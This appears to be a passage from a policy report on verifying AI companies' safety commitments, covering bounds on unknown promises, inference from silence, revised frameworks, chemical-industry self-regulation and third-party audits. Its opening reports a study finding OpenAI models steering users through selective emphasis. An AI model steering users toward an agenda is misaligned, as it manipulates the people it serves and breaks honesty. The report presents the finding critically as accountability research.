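OpenAI's rules said that its models must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by selective emphasis. The result is evidence of a gap between that rule and practice, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had trained their models to behave this way deliberately or by accident. As with constitutions, good conduct can also exist without a promise. Finke and Casper found no statement from Google or Alibaba about such conflicts of interest, yet those companies' models showed no evidence of favouritism.

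Tests of released models cannot show how a company guards its model weights, how it uses models it keeps internal, or whether it ever delayed a release. To check promises about these matters, researchers have to work with incomplete records.

### Putting bounds on what is unknown

Suppose a company made 30 promises. Public documents show that it kept 16, but nobody outside knows about the other 14. If the company broke all 14, it kept 53% of its promises, and if it kept all 14, it kept 100%. The evidence supports that whole range. New evidence can narrow it from either end:

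| Evidence | Kept | Broken | Unknown | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 16 | 0 | 14 | 53% to 100% |
| Leaks show that the company broke six of the 14 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 53% to 80% |
| A reviewer then confirms that it kept five others | 21 | 6 | 3 | 70% to 80% |

Scoring every unknown promise as zero gives only a lower bound. Wang and colleagues used this rule and found that the average company passed 16 of 30 items, or 53%, so the true average could be higher. The rule does give companies a reason to disclose more.

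Even the lower bound depends on the documents being true. If a reviewer found that two of the 16 documented promises had been broken, the lower bound would fall to 14 out of 30, or 47%.

Ranges also show when a ranking is justified. Suppose a second company has documented keeping 25 of its 30 promises, so it kept between 83% and 100%. The first company's original range of 53% to 100% overlaps with this, so either could have the better record. Once leaks show that the first company broke six promises, it cannot have kept more than 80%, so the second company is certainly ahead. Further evidence that the second company kept its promises could not have settled the question, because the first might still have kept all of its own.

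### What silence means

A range makes no assumption about how likely the unknown promises are to have been kept. Sometimes a company's silence is itself evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 60% belief that a company kept a promise. If it broke the promise, there is a 10% chance that it would still publish something that looked like evidence of keeping it. If it kept the promise, there is a 70% chance that it would publish evidence. When the company publishes nothing, the probability that it kept the promise is:

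(0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.18 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 33%

Now suppose that the company has good reasons for secrecy and would publish evidence only 20% of the time, even if it had kept the promise:

(0.60 × 0.80) ÷ (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.48 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 57%

A company's silence is a serious warning if an honest company would usually publish, but it hardly changes the observer's belief if even honest companies rarely do. Observers can estimate only roughly how often an honest company would publish.

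What can be inferred from a company's silence depends on what it promised. Silence about the security of model weights is weak evidence of a broken promise, and so is silence about what a company has told a government, which it may not be free to reveal. Silence about a reward for people who report flaws is stronger evidence, because the reward works only if outsiders know about it. Wang and colleagues were therefore surprised that eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. If a company promised to publish something by a certain date, silence after that date means it broke the promise.

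Observers can also check whether rivals have published evidence on the same promise. If several have done so without apparent harm, the need for secrecy is a less convincing excuse for those that haven't.

### When a company rewrites its promise

Researchers should score a company's conduct against both the original and current text of a promise, and record the revision as a separate event. If they used only the current text, a company could improve its score by lowering its standards, a problem that also arises with presidential term limits. Using only the original text would mean counting every deviation from an old promise as a failure, even if the company had good reasons to change it.

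The rule also protects companies that become stricter. Suppose a company promises to test its models every six months, later shortens this to three, and then goes five months between tests. It has broken its current promise but kept the original one. It should not look worse than a rival that left its limit at six months and also took five.

The entry for each revision should give its date, the old and new wording, the company's reasons, and how close its models were to any threshold that changed. Stelling and colleagues found that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. Their example is xAI, whose draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted them. A draft is not a firm promise,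 so the omission does not prove a breach, but xAI should explain the timing.

*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that the idea of a gap treats principles as fixed in advance and can hide how people's understanding of responsibility develops while they build AI systems. The objection is persuasive for a principle such as fairness, since developers may not know what it requires until they have to choose data for a particular system, but much less so for a promise to publish a report within six months.

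### Are companies too unlike states?

Researchers have already used methods similar to those designed for governments to study self-regulation in the chemical industry. Chemical firms shared the features of AI companies that could make such methods unsuitable: trade secrets, competitors that might exploit what they disclosed, and no electorate that could vote their leaders out.

In 1984, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. As public trust in the chemical industry fell, its main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Members had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and reported on their own progress. The association had expelled no members for failing to comply.

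King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what was typical for a plant of its size and type. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of the programme, so simply comparing emissions would have made it look harmful. King and Lenox therefore examined how fast firms improved.

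Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Meanwhile, toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so a study of members alone might have credited the programme with an improvement that was happening anyway.

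This research was possible despite trade secrets and competition because the US government required plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be "almost impossible". New disclosure laws require some documents and incident reports from AI developers, but nothing comparable to yearly emissions figures from thousands of plants. Researchers also have no agreed unit of AI risk that they could add up like pounds of a toxic chemical.

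The lack of an electorate affects enforcement more than measurement. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation by American nuclear power operators, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. A federal regulator backed the nuclear programme. The operators' association twice gave the regulator critical information about a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King observes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

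Outside checks may not be enough, however. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. One possible reason is means–ends decoupling, since the original codes required certain management practices but set no limits on emissions.

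Companies and states also break promises for some of the same reasons. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) applies the idea of decoupling to AI ethics and notes that gaps between stated policy and practice can start with individual staff who have unclear roles, few resources or conflicting incentives.

### The records that would help most

In the example with 30 promises, each promise whose outcome is unknown adds about 3.3 percentage points to the range. The most useful records are therefore those that show whether several promises were kept. The best would be a complete file on each decision to release or hold back a model, with the dated test results, the safeguards and the names of those who approved the decision. It could show whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether the model crossed a threshold and what the company did about it. The files would have to include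 models that never reached the public.

| Record | What it could settle | Confidentiality, according to Homewood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from governments | Whether a company shared the information it promised | Low |
| Board minutes and approval emails | Who approved a release, and whether they knew the risks | Medium |
| Full test results | Whether tests took place on time and what they found | High |
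| System logs | Who had access to model weights | High |
| Records of computing use | Whether safety teams received their promised share | Not rated separately |

Confirmation from governments would be the easiest to get. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that two of the 16 companies had shared non-public information with the US government, but none for the other 14. Officials could settle those 14 unknown items by saying whether each company had shared information, without revealing what it was.

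A trusted reviewer could read the more sensitive records on the public's behalf and publish only whether the company had kept each promise, broken it or left too little evidence to tell. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, but that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. They propose giving auditors secure access to records of computing use and governance, and letting them interview staff. Outside reviewers with inside access have found gaps that public documents did not show. METR (2026) found some at Anthropic, but none severely undermined the company's main published claims.

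A suitable reviewer may be hard to find. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly for their experience of compliance reviews but poorly for their knowledge of advanced AI. Specialist AI evaluators have the opposite strengths, so a joint team might work best. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Even then, their highest level of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

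Any verdict also needs a date and should identify the models and policies it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems.
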